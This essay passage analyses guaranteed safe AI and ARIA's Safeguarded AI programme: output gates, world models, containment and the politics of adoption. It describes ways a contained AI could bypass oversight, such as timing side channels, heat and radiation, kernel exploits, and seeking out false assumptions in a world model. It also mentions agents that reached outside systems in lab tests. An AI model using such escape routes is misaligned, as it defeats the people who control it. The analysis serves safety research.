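One commenter on Ammann's post suggests guarding against persuasion by limiting how many bits an AI can send. People could assume that nobody can manipulate them with fewer than N bits and stop using the AI before it has sent that many. The limit would depend on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than 1,000 in a year. The proposal is appealing because it replaces an impossibly complicated model of human psychology with a single number. But nobody knows what N is, as the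 commenter admits, and it presumably depends on what people have agreed to do when they receive each bit.

Counting bits also doesn't show that the answer is safe. The 2010 post raises the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. If so, the best cure could be deadly even though the AI had no influence over which cure was best. The specification must therefore rule out harmful answers as well as allow only one answer.

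Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that an AI that can only answer or refuse can't do any harm. This seems too strong, even if every answer is safe. If a country relied on an AI to run its power grid, the AI could do a lot of damage by refusing to answer during a cold winter. A backup controller would help, as long as people maintain it.

### Effects that are not outputs

The AI can also send information by choosing when to answer. If it has an hour to reply and people can see the second at which the answer arrives, it can choose among 3,600 moments. That choice can carry almost 12 bits, many times more than the answer itself. In the 2010 post, the filter prevents this by always reporting after exactly 10 minutes. Commenters on Ammann's post point out that the AI's use of electricity could also carry information. So could its internal computations, if researchers study them to find out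 what the AI is thinking.

These effects are a problem for premise 5 because they bypass the gate. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* notes that any computer gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and that what a superintelligence could do with them is hard to know. An AI might also find a flaw in the computer it runs on and escape over a network without ever submitting an output. Somebody could steal the AI and run it without a gate. Premise 5 is true only if the computer is sealed so well that the AI can affect the world only through the gate.

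The gate therefore needs containment, which the 2024 framework does not supply. Dalrymple and colleagues say that guaranteed safe AI leaves the choice of containment method open. In his 2026 interview, Dalrymple called boxing the easy part. He accepted that the highest of the security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, was still out of reach, but expected AI companies to reach it within a few years because they want to stop rivals from spying on them. He thinks a good enough container could hold a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years, after which the AI might find a way to exploit new physics.

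This is an unproven forecast. The AI agents that reached outside systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic are a reason to be cautious about it, although neither company was using containers that met the standard he has in mind. Ammann makes a narrower claim about which AIs the approach could handle. She aims it at systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, which excludes the most extreme superintelligences.

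The best way to make containment into a theorem is to verify its parts. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, do this for PocketFlow, a small program that lets language models take actions such as using a network or changing files. They represent the AI as a procedure that can return any action at all, and prove a theorem of this form:

For every sequence of actions that the AI requests: every effect that PocketFlow produces obeys the policy.

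Like the theorems about seL4, this one holds however clever the AI is. Moon and Varshney say this is, as far as they know, the first such proof for an agent framework. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and Dafny checked the result. The specification concerns the kinds of action PocketFlow carries out, so it can forbid the AI from using the network but can't require it to be truthful.

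The theorem has the same gap as the gate, but at a lower level of the system, because it assumes that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through PocketFlow. It doesn't cover flaws in the operating system, the sandbox (the software that isolates the program) or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let programs gain privileges they should not have had. They recommend ordinary isolation as well as their proof. A stronger container would need a verified kernel such as seL4, verified hardware beneath it, and physical shielding against heat and radio signals. Maximalists tend to dismiss narrow components such as the verified kernel and hardware.

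A simple bound shows how much depends on them. Let n be the number of outputs that people accept, ε the highest probability that any one of them causes catastrophe, and δ (delta) the probability that the AI escapes or gets round the gate in some other way. If an escape always leads to catastrophe, then:

risk ≤ nε + δ.

Suppose people accept 1,000 outputs, ε is 1 in a million and δ is 5 per cent. The risk is then at most 5.1 per cent, and nearly all of that bound comes from the container. Making the proofs about outputs ten times stricter would lower the bound only to 5.01 per cent, while cutting δ to 1 per cent with better verified components would lower it to 1.1 per cent.

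A maximalist could reply that the components reduce the risk here only because there is also a gate. That is a reasonable defence of the gate, but it doesn't show that component guarantees do little, because in this example they account for almost all of the remaining possible improvement.

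## The objection that world-model guarantees leave gaps of their own

The bound on a gated AI's risk, nε + δ, assumes that the world model and the safety specification are right. If either leaves something out, the AI can do harm through whatever is missing, with the verifier's approval. Maximalists object to component guarantees because a verified kernel does nothing to stop persuasion. The same objection applies to the gate, since every omission is an unverified channel. For example, a proof about a mask does nothing to stop a chemical reaction that the world model omits.

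Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that people who check an AI against a world model have "just moved [the original problem] around a bit", because they now have to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they asked directly what could go wrong and why.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the charge against the 2024 framework more formally. If an AI's whole class of models is wrong, its policy can pass the verifier and still be "objectively catastrophic". For example, an AI that underestimates its chance of getting caught may have a deceptive policy that is optimal under its own model. This criticism is strongest when the AI's own beliefs serve as the world model. Dalrymple wants people to audit the model, so a catastrophe would also require the auditors to miss the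 mistake.

### A bound with four terms

The risk from a gated AI depends on four probabilities:

- ε is the proven bound on the probability of the specified harm, if the world model is right.
- δ is the chance that the world breaks one of the model's assumptions.
- σ (sigma) is the chance that the specification leaves out the harm that the AI's output causes.
- β (beta) is the chance that the AI's effects bypass the gate, for example because the container fails. (The earlier bound called this δ.)

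Together they give:

risk ≤ ε + δ + σ + β.

The theorem applies if the model's assumptions hold, the specification covers the harm, and nothing bypasses the gate. That case contributes at most ε to the total risk. The chance that any of these conditions fails is at most δ + σ + β. As with the batteries and the cooler, the failures need not be independent for this bound to hold.

Suppose that ε is 1 in a million, δ and σ are each 1 in 100, and β is 1 in 1,000. Nobody has measured any of these for a real gate, but the sum shows which terms matter:

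| Change | Bound on total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1001% |
| ε becomes a thousand times smaller | 2.1000% |
| ε becomes a hundred times larger | 2.11% |
| β halves | 2.05% |
| δ halves | 1.6% |
| δ and σ both fall to 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

With these values, the total bound is about 21,000 times ε, so making the proof stricter, or even a hundred times looser, would barely change it. If society tolerates a risk of only 1 in a million, the gate doesn't justify confidence that the risk is that low. This is a problem even for the modest conclusion that world-model guarantees are the only way to justify such confidence.

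A footnote in the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives a way to think about δ. If the model has at most a probability d of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − d)ⁿ. Suppose each step lasts an hour and d is 1 in a million. The chance that the model fails at some point is then about 0.9 per cent over a year and 8.4 per cent over ten years. To keep δ near 1 per cent for a decade, the model's chance of being wrong each hour would have to be roughly nine times lower.

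The same problem affects any claim that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. That flaw rate may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

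Their formula also shows how pessimistic the four-term bound can be, because the bound assumes that every gap leads to catastrophe. If only one gap in a thousand did, the total in the example would fall from 2.1 per cent to about 22 in a million. Assuming so low a rate may be fair for a bridge or a particle collider, since nobody is looking for the flaw in the engineers' argument, but it is much less safe for an AI that might look for the flaw and use it.

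Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those in the background theory, the model and the calculations. Formal proof is an excellent defence against calculation errors, but it does nothing about a bad theory or model. Calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about 1 per 1,000 simple calculations, based partly on how often hospitals get drug doses wrong. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A formal contract between the two programs could have caught the mismatch if it had specified units.

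### Objections to the world model

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls Hatfield-Dodds's talk and a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson the two most substantive critiques Ammann knew of. Three of Dickson's objections concern the world model.

He argues that proofs apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, not to the world itself. He also argues that even a good model needs detailed data about the state of the world when the AI acts. He thinks success in verifying software is poor evidence that physical systems can be verified. For example, engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely or that a defective transistor wouldn't make the program fail.

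Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. Her main reply is that the model can be a sound overapproximation, which only has to include whatever really happens. To build one, modellers can use imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability with a set of them. If chemists know only that a reaction has a 1 to 5 per cent chance of occurring, the model keeps the whole range and the proof has to hold for every value in it.

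This also helps with initial conditions. The battery-powered device from the earlier example can warm a litre of water by at most about 2.4 degrees. If the water starts between 10 and 20 degrees and gains no other heat, it stays below 22.5, so nobody has to measure its exact starting temperature. But that range is too wide to prove that the water stays below 21, even if it actually started at 12. If it started at 30, the proof doesn't apply. Widening the range lowers δ, but it also makes the gate reject more safe designs.

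Dickson's objection therefore shows that someone has to justify the range by means other than the proof, but not that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues concede something similar in another footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

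In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wants harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics, which no AI can violate, however clever it is. The known laws could be incomplete, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also requiring that the system never enter conditions where current theories might fail. That could make errors in the physics very unlikely, but errors about cells, buildings and people would remain, and those seem far more likely to matter.

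Ammann's next safeguard is a runtime monitor, which hands control to a backup if events depart from what the model allows. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of the model's failures in time, δ in the example falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the total falls from 2.1 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring, but commented on Ammann's post that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is true of an unconditional guarantee, which nobody could have. A conditional guarantee needs something to check its conditions, so it is consistent to have both a guarantee and a monitor. His remark still makes the gate look less special, because a proof that depends on a monitor and a backup is one layer of defence among several. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, describes the approach in roughly those terms and concludes that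 its name is a misnomer.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more ambitious argument that good enough world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require it to predict the world well. So if AI can be that dangerous, they reason, sufficiently accurate world models can exist.

This doesn't follow, because an attacker and a verifier need different things from a model. An AI could find one plan that works without being able to bound the effects of every output it might produce. It could also pick a plan that works however the things it is uncertain about turn out. And an accurate model inside a neural network would be of little use to auditors who couldn't read it.

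The maximalist argument also needs a model of more than physics and biology. *AI and World Models* (2026), which favours using world models to control AI, holds that they must cover the social and mental worlds too. Ammann doesn't expect guaranteed safe AI to work there, and she regards a formal definition of safety for open-ended conversation as intractable. Like Dalrymple, she thinks the method suits areas that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about these areas when they argue that the method is feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. He adds that different advocates often make the two arguments. This is a fair complaint against the maximalist argument, which needs both claims to be true of the same system.

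Ammann and Dickson also disagree about whether AI will make the modelling easier. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models, look for contradictions and generate surprising consequences for people to check. Dickson replies that AI has mostly helped with proving, while the earlier steps of modelling and specification are harder. If only a superintelligence can do them, its help will come too late. When Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware", another commenter objected that less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper. That defence is weaker in late 2026, because the modelling work is still mostly theoretical.

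### Ruling out viral entry

Ammann replied to Dickson with a test for viruses that pairs each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells. If, for illustration, the virus has 20 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds on their surface, the test requires 100,000 small calculations. That is a lot of work, but far less than simulating a whole body, which Dickson thought necessary.

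The test would wrongly forbid some vaccines as well as the gene therapies that Ammann mentions, because these vaccines also work by using modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells.

The test could also wrongly approve a dangerous virus if its assumptions about entry are false. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a model that includes only proteins could miss them. HIV usually needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, so a test that checks one human protein at a time might find none that is sufficient. An approved virus might also mutate after its release, and the proof would cover only the original sequence. A competent modeller would include these well-known facts, but omissions like these contribute to δ, and a modeller may miss facts that are less well known.

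Modellers could be more cautious by flagging any sequence whose product binds to anything on the surface of a human cell. This should catch both influenza and HIV, but it would also catch a great many drugs, and Ammann accepts that binding alone is too broad a test. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using it to prepare defences rather than to ban every flagged sequence. Scientists would look for an antibody against each flagged sequence and block synthesis only when they found none. They would keep the antibody designs in a database, have clinics ready to make them, and scan genetic material from the environment for the flagged threats.

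Ammann says that all this is beyond current capabilities. The extra layers also share a weakness with the original test. If the model failed to flag a virus, the database would have no antibody for it, and a monitor that scanned only for flagged sequences would miss it. The layers would help much more if they didn't all depend on the same model. For example, a monitor could report any unfamiliar sequence that was spreading fast.

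Hatfield-Dodds criticises Tegmark and Omohundro for proposing that DNA synthesisers should prove that their products are safe for humans. He says such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material found in people does, and that the proof would require quantum chemistry.

The objection is strong against attempts to prove that a sequence is harmless in every way. It is weaker against Ammann's test, which doesn't require knowing what every molecule in the body does. But even her test needs a complete list of the routes into a cell and reliable bounds on 100,000 interactions. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and useful. Neither has the evidence to settle this, because nobody has built the test.

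Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark meant the synthesiser only to check sequences against the biosafety board's list, not to work out which ones are safe. This avoids the thousand years of microbiology, but it turns the proof into a component guarantee. The theorem would be that the machine makes only sequences on the list, which is a relation between inputs and outputs. The knowledge of what harms people would come from the board, and the theorem wouldn't cover the board's mistakes, such as approving two short sequences that someone could join to make a dangerous one.

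### Writing down what counts as harm

The specification can fail even if the world model is perfect. Suppose the specification for a power grid requires only that no line ever overloads. An AI could meet it by cutting power to a city in winter. The model might correctly predict that people would freeze, but the verifier would approve the plan because nobody had listed freezing as a harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that easily measured stand-ins for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once an AI optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning.

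Programmers face a small version of this problem whenever they ask an AI for code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program might keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A proof that the program does one of these doesn't help someone who wanted the other. The central difficulty, according to Lahiri, is that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

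Even experts can miss gaps in the specification of a very short program. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would meet both conditions. The specification should also have required that everything in both lists appear in the result.

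An automated test found the mistake. It alters the outputs in correct input-output examples and measures how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. If the test changes this to an empty list and the specification still accepts it, the specification is incomplete. Across the full evaluation, such tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies.

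Asking users about ambiguous cases also helps. A system called TiCoder finds inputs for which different versions of the AI's code give different outputs, then prompts the user to say which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. In separate work, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a set of large Java projects.

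These results are encouraging for ordinary software, but for catastrophic harm they mostly show how hard it would be to get σ down to 1 per cent. Developers who had help still misjudged about a sixth of short programs. The automated test depends on examples with known answers, and on somebody generating the right kinds of mistake. Lahiri wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI naturally make, but a hostile AI could look for mistakes of other kinds. *Intent Formalization* also lists the move from benchmark problems to real systems as an open challenge.

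According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), no current system can turn ambiguous requirements in ordinary language into specifications verified as correct and complete across open-ended tasks. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a less demanding approach, a structured record of what an AI agent should do, which evidence it may rely on, which steps it should follow and what authority it has. In its example, an agent rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting moves, and the record requires the agent to ask if the new time is missing. Such a record could prevent many misunderstandings without a full formal specification, but it puts no bound on those that remain.

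Ammann replies that a safety specification need not capture everything people value. It can rule out dangerous states for a particular system and leave performance to a separate specification. A grid operator, for example, might require that voltages stay within certain limits and that hospitals keep their power. For a grid, this makes the safety specification much easier to write, because engineers know most of the ways a grid can harm people. But a general AI can cause harm in so many settings that the list of dangerous states may be as hard to complete as the list of channels in premise 4.

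Ammann also notes that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people intend and what they specify. She adds that a written specification at least lets many people look for what is missing, but she doesn't claim that this closes the gap.

### How far the symmetry goes

Dalrymple and colleagues call the objection about inaccurate models "fully general". Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good defence of guaranteed safe AI as one approach among several, but it undercuts the maximalist argument, because it implies that the gate and its rivals all reduce the risk without removing it. If an unproven channel makes a verified kernel nearly worthless, an unproven assumption should make the gate nearly worthless too. If the gate is instead valuable because its gaps are small,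 then making gaps smaller is valuable, and verified components are valuable for the same reason.

The two kinds of gap still differ in size. A proof about a kernel excludes persuasion and biology by design, whereas the gaps in a world model are only what its builders missed or got wrong. If a general AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe and half of that risk comes through software, perfect software would still leave a 10 per cent chance. A gate with the values in the earlier example would leave at most 2.1 per cent, provided that δ and σ really are as low as 1 in 100.

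Explicit assumptions are also easier to check. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that with proofs about each part and the connections between them, any errors would have to come from a model that doesn't match the world or a specification that doesn't match what people want. Auditors would then know where to look. They could also build a second world model separately. If each model had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous output, and the errors were independent, both would approve it only 1 time in 10,000. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same reason. But two teams that learned from the same textbooks would probably share some errors.

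But a model of the whole world needs many assumptions. If it has 10,000, δ can be as low as 1 per cent only if the average assumption is about 99.9999 per cent certain. If each assumption independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 63 per cent. The seL4 proof also makes assumptions, about hardware for example, but few enough that a small team can examine them all.

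A capable AI might also search for false assumptions in the world model. Suppose a million designs would pass verification and 100 of them are dangerous in ways the model misses. A design picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, but a hostile AI that could recognise the 100 would pick one every time. The AI has to read the world model to write proofs about it, so it would have the full list of assumptions. A sealed AI can't run experiments to find out which are false, but it might work some of them out from its training data, or by understanding chemistry better than the people who wrote the model.

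The unique-answer requirement should prevent this kind of sabotage, because it removes the AI's choice among the million designs, but it doesn't prevent a related problem that requires no malice. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a coating makes masks filter superbly but gives off a poison that the model omits. The model would then rank masks with the coating above the safe ones, and the unique best design would be poisonous. The harder the AI searches for the best design, the more likely it is to find such an error. Asking for any design that is good enough would reduce this risk, but it would let the AI choose among designs again.

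δ therefore depends on the AI and the request as well as the model. If people ask for a small change to a familiar mask, the design will probably stay within conditions that scientists have tested, and 1 in 100 may be far too pessimistic. If they ask a superintelligence for the best possible design in a field nobody has explored, the same model could be wrong about the one answer it approves.

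## How much a gated AI could do, and whether everyone would use the gate

A world model is more reliable for some requests than for others, so advocates want to use the gate only where people can say in advance what would count as harm. This restriction makes the guarantees more credible, but it leaves a gated AI able to do much less than an ungated one. Premise 7 holds only if everyone with a sufficiently powerful AI accepts that limit.

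### What the gate would exclude

The AIs Ammann has in mind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* are already more capable than systems that could greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm, but not so capable that they could discover new physics by computation alone. Such an AI might manipulate anyone who talks to it, copy itself out of the laboratory, or do research to improve itself. Ammann expects current tests and training methods to be insufficient for these systems.

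She also excludes some uses of these AIs, including chatbots and problems that depend on individual people's behaviour, unless that behaviour averages out.

Suppose a million households each have a 10 per cent chance of running a kettle at a given moment. If they decide independently, the number of kettles in use will almost certainly be within 1,500 of 100,000, and a grid operator can rely on that. The operator does have to allow for times when people don't decide independently, such as half-time in a football match, when many of them may make tea. But an average doesn't help when a plan depends on whether one particular minister signs an order.

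The gate can therefore close the persuasion channel only by preventing the AI from talking to people. This works, because nobody then has to prove that a conversation is harmless, but it rules out tutoring, legal advice, negotiation and most of what people now use chatbots for.

Ammann thinks the method suits electricity grids, supply chains and the management of research projects. In his original thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple looked for well-understood problems that are hard mainly because "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also wanted problems that people already had a way of handling, so that they could compare the AI with it.

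Dalrymple guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that about 5 to 12 per cent of GDP would qualify, because it comes from tasks for which people could, given enough time, write a specification with a unique answer. He didn't describe any survey or calculation behind this range. In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year, it would come to between £150 billion and £360 billion. Dalrymple called this share a lot, but "way less" than AI could do without the restriction.

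A share of GDP also differs from a share of what AI could contribute. If ungated AI could do only half of all work by value, the same tasks would make up 10 to 24 per cent of its contribution. If ungated AI created new industries, their share could be much smaller than 5 per cent. Dalrymple does think it fortunate that many of the well-defined problems are in critical infrastructure, where reliability matters most.

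Ammann responds to the complaint that this approach is too narrow by arguing that, although each application would do one job, people could use the same workflow to produce many applications, which together would have a fairly wide reach. Developers could also reuse a world model and specification with a better AI, so the work of making AI safe would be spread over several generations.

This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the method would be useless. But a gated AI would still be less general than an ungated one, because grid controllers and delivery planners can't negotiate a contract, however many of them there are. The applications may also affect one another. Dalrymple's thesis gives the example of a lockdown, which changes when people use electricity, so a model of an epidemic and a model of a power grid have to work together. A hundred applications form 4,950 pairs, and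 somebody has to check which of those pairs interact. Dalrymple wanted a common modelling language partly for this reason.

### Narrow uses of a general AI

A narrow use of a general AI restricts the AI as well as the product, which distinguishes it from a narrow component, though the two are easy to confuse. The seL4 kernel, for example, is a component, and the theorems about it hold no matter who wrote it or what else they were doing.

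A June 2025 call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to make "narrower AI applications" with mathematical guarantees. Suppose the contained AI designs a controller for a national power grid. The AI may know a great deal about virology, psychology and hacking, but the only things that leave the facility are the controller and a proof that it keeps the grid within safe limits.

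Once the controller is running, the proof about it is much like a component guarantee, except that it includes a model of the grid. The gate adds the restriction that the AI can affect the world only through the controller. If the same company also sells access to the AI that designed the controller as a chatbot, the controller is just as safe, but people have little protection from the AI.

In the maximalist argument, "general" describes the AI inside the container, not the work that comes out. Most of the protection against catastrophe comes from forbidding all but the permitted uses of that AI, and the forbidden uses could be worth far more.

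### Why a developer might leave

Dalrymple saw this problem from the start. He argues in his thesis that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives", and part of the programme was meant to show that organisations would use gated AI. An appendix models the choice between gated and mainstream AI as a game between two rivals.

Ungated AI is more valuable in the model, but it is also more likely to cause an accident that leaves both players with nothing. A player who stays gated while the other doesn't will almost certainly lose the race. But the gate is temporary. For T years, gated AI gives a fraction α₀ of the value of ungated AI. By then it has made the world safe enough for people to use AI without a gate, and they get the full value from then on. Later benefits count for less, at a discount rate of 5.33 per cent a year. The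 fraction of the total value that the players keep is:

α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ), where γ = 1/1.0533.

If T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9 per cent, α is about 66 per cent.

To see what this implies, suppose that gated AI never causes an accident and that an ungated player always beats a gated one. Suppose also that the loser of a race keeps half the value if the winner's AI turns out to be safe. (These are simplifications of Dalrymple's model, and the half is an invented figure.) If winning the race with safe ungated AI is worth 1, the players can expect:

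| Chance that ungated AI causes an accident | Each player, if both stay gated | A player who leaves alone | A player who stays alone | Each player, if both leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

If the accident risk is 50 per cent, neither player gains by leaving while the other stays. But a player who expects the other to leave should leave too, because it then gets 0.38 by leaving and 0.25 by staying. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the players can cooperate if each trusts the other to stay.

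If the risk is 20 per cent, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by leaving, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stayed. If the risk is only 5 per cent, both prefer the race, a situation Dalrymple calls deadlock. He also finds that a higher accident risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The length of the wait matters more than how useful gated AI is in the meantime. With a wait of 10 years, cutting α₀ from 16.9 to 5 per cent lowers α only from 66 to 62 per cent, because most of the value comes after the wait. Doubling the wait to 20 years lowers α to 46 per cent, and a player would then gain by leaving even if the accident risk were 50 per cent.

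This is a problem for the maximalist argument, which sets no date after which people can stop checking a general AI's outputs. If the gate is permanent, α equals α₀. If we take Dalrymple's guess about GDP as a rough value for α₀, a player would have reason to keep using the gate only if ungated AI had more than an 88 per cent chance of causing an accident, or more than 95 per cent at the lower end of his range. Few governments or companies are likely to believe the risk is that high.

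A single developer that stops using the gate may be enough to bring back the original danger. Suppose 20 developers have AIs that matter, and each has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its AI behind a gate. If they decide independently, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one won't. According to the strong version of premise 3, that single AI would do nearly as much harm through the open channels as 20 ungated ones. A maximalist could reply that gating 19 AIs out of 20 still prevents a lot of accidents. That may well be true, but someone who proves only four components out of five could also say that their work prevents a lot of accidents.

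### What a law or treaty would have to do

A government could deter developers from leaving by penalising those who do. In the row with a 20 per cent accident risk, a player gains 0.14 by leaving while its rival stays, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 0.14 would remove the incentive. If inspectors catch only half of those who leave, the penalty has to exceed 0.28.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes a law that would make AGI illegal unless it came with provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. He compares this with drug law, which he says forbids companies from selling a drug without any figures for how many people will suffer bad side effects.

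Requiring developers to produce evidence before they release something dangerous is sensible, and the comparison with drug approval makes the proposal sound less radical. But the comparison supports the quantitative version of the proposal better than the provable one. Drug companies give a drug to people and count the side effects, rather than proving from the laws of chemistry that it is safe. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Developers can't release a superintelligence 3,000 times to measure how often it causes a catastrophe, so a bound on that risk would have to come from a world model.

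A law requiring a quantitative safety bound would also have to say how low the bound must be, because otherwise a developer could comply by proving that its AI had at most a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. The law would have to apply before sale as well, unlike the one in Tegmark's comparison, because an AI might escape while its developers were still testing it.

For premise 7 to hold, governments would have to do at least the following:

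- Define which AIs need a gate, including any that turn out to be more capable than their developers expected.
- Set the highest acceptable risk, and decide who approves the world models and specifications.
- Find developers who hide their AIs, and stop people from running stolen or openly published ones.
- Apply the rules in every country that has enough computing power to build a dangerous AI.

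Proofs could help with some of this. Ammann argues that they let rivals check claims about each other's AI without trusting each other. A country might prove, for instance, that a computer cluster had used no more than an agreed amount of computing power to train an AI. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, would let the country do this without disclosing anything else. In his thesis, Dalrymple imagined ARIA's open-source tools becoming a platform for countries to check one another's compliance with agreed rules.

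Proofs about a country's computing clusters would make a treaty easier to enforce once countries had signed it. But a proof about one cluster doesn't show that the country has no others, and proofs can't make a government want to sign.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was an attempt to make such an agreement more likely. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one area, such as balancing a grid, and so persuade scientists around the world that gated AI was a practical route to safety. He thought people then expected this route to take 30 years and meanwhile deliver 3 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. He hoped a successful programme would change those estimates to 13 years and 6 per cent.

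By the formula above, that would raise α from about 23 to 54 per cent. If people also thought the accident risk was 50 per cent, this would be just enough to make staying gated worthwhile, as long as everyone else did too.

The programme planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the programme's machine learning. The organisation had to be a non-profit, with a board whose only mission was to make sure its decisions about AI served humanity. Applicants also had to explain how they would avoid creating incentives to race. Applications closed on 1 October 2025.

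ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple wrote that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", without a specialised team, and that he would more likely than not have selected nobody. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the process, he quickly agreed. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

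The next cut has more to do with premise 7. ARIA had planned a second round of funding for applications in areas such as energy and telecommunications, to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than giving people a general-purpose chatbot. In 2026 ARIA dropped that round and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It is much harder to persuade people to use a gate when they can already get powerful AI without one.

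Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026 and became its technical adviser. The handover isn't much evidence against the method, because he had already served for almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says programme directors typically serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension.

In May 2026, Ammann published a new thesis that gives two reasons for the change of plan. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA stopped looking for a machine-learning team and moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become "less likely", so the programme would now aim to make society more resilient instead.

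Ammann's plan still includes some systems that resemble small gates. For example, a controller might run a factory while a monitor watches it and a backup stands ready, with a proof about all three together. This would be useful even if nobody outside the factory adopted the same arrangement. She notes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it".

Later news suggests the same. In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme out of the research area that Dalrymple set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) and into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA has announced eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can make formal verification practical on a larger scale. It is also inviting more teams to build verified security software, which a separate team will attack. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million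 to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October 2026. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The programme's history is only a partial test of premise 7. Dalrymple's theory was that a working demonstration would change people's minds, but ARIA cancelled the main demonstrations before they started, so nobody knows whether a successful one would have produced a consensus. But the people with the strongest reasons to pursue universal adoption stopped planning around it within about two years.

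### Possible in principle, but not by agreement

Dalrymple is blunter than ARIA about the politics. He told The Cognitive Revolution that in all his work from 2022 to 2025, he assumed countries would coordinate so that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous followed his method or an equivalent one. He no longer thinks such coordination is feasible.

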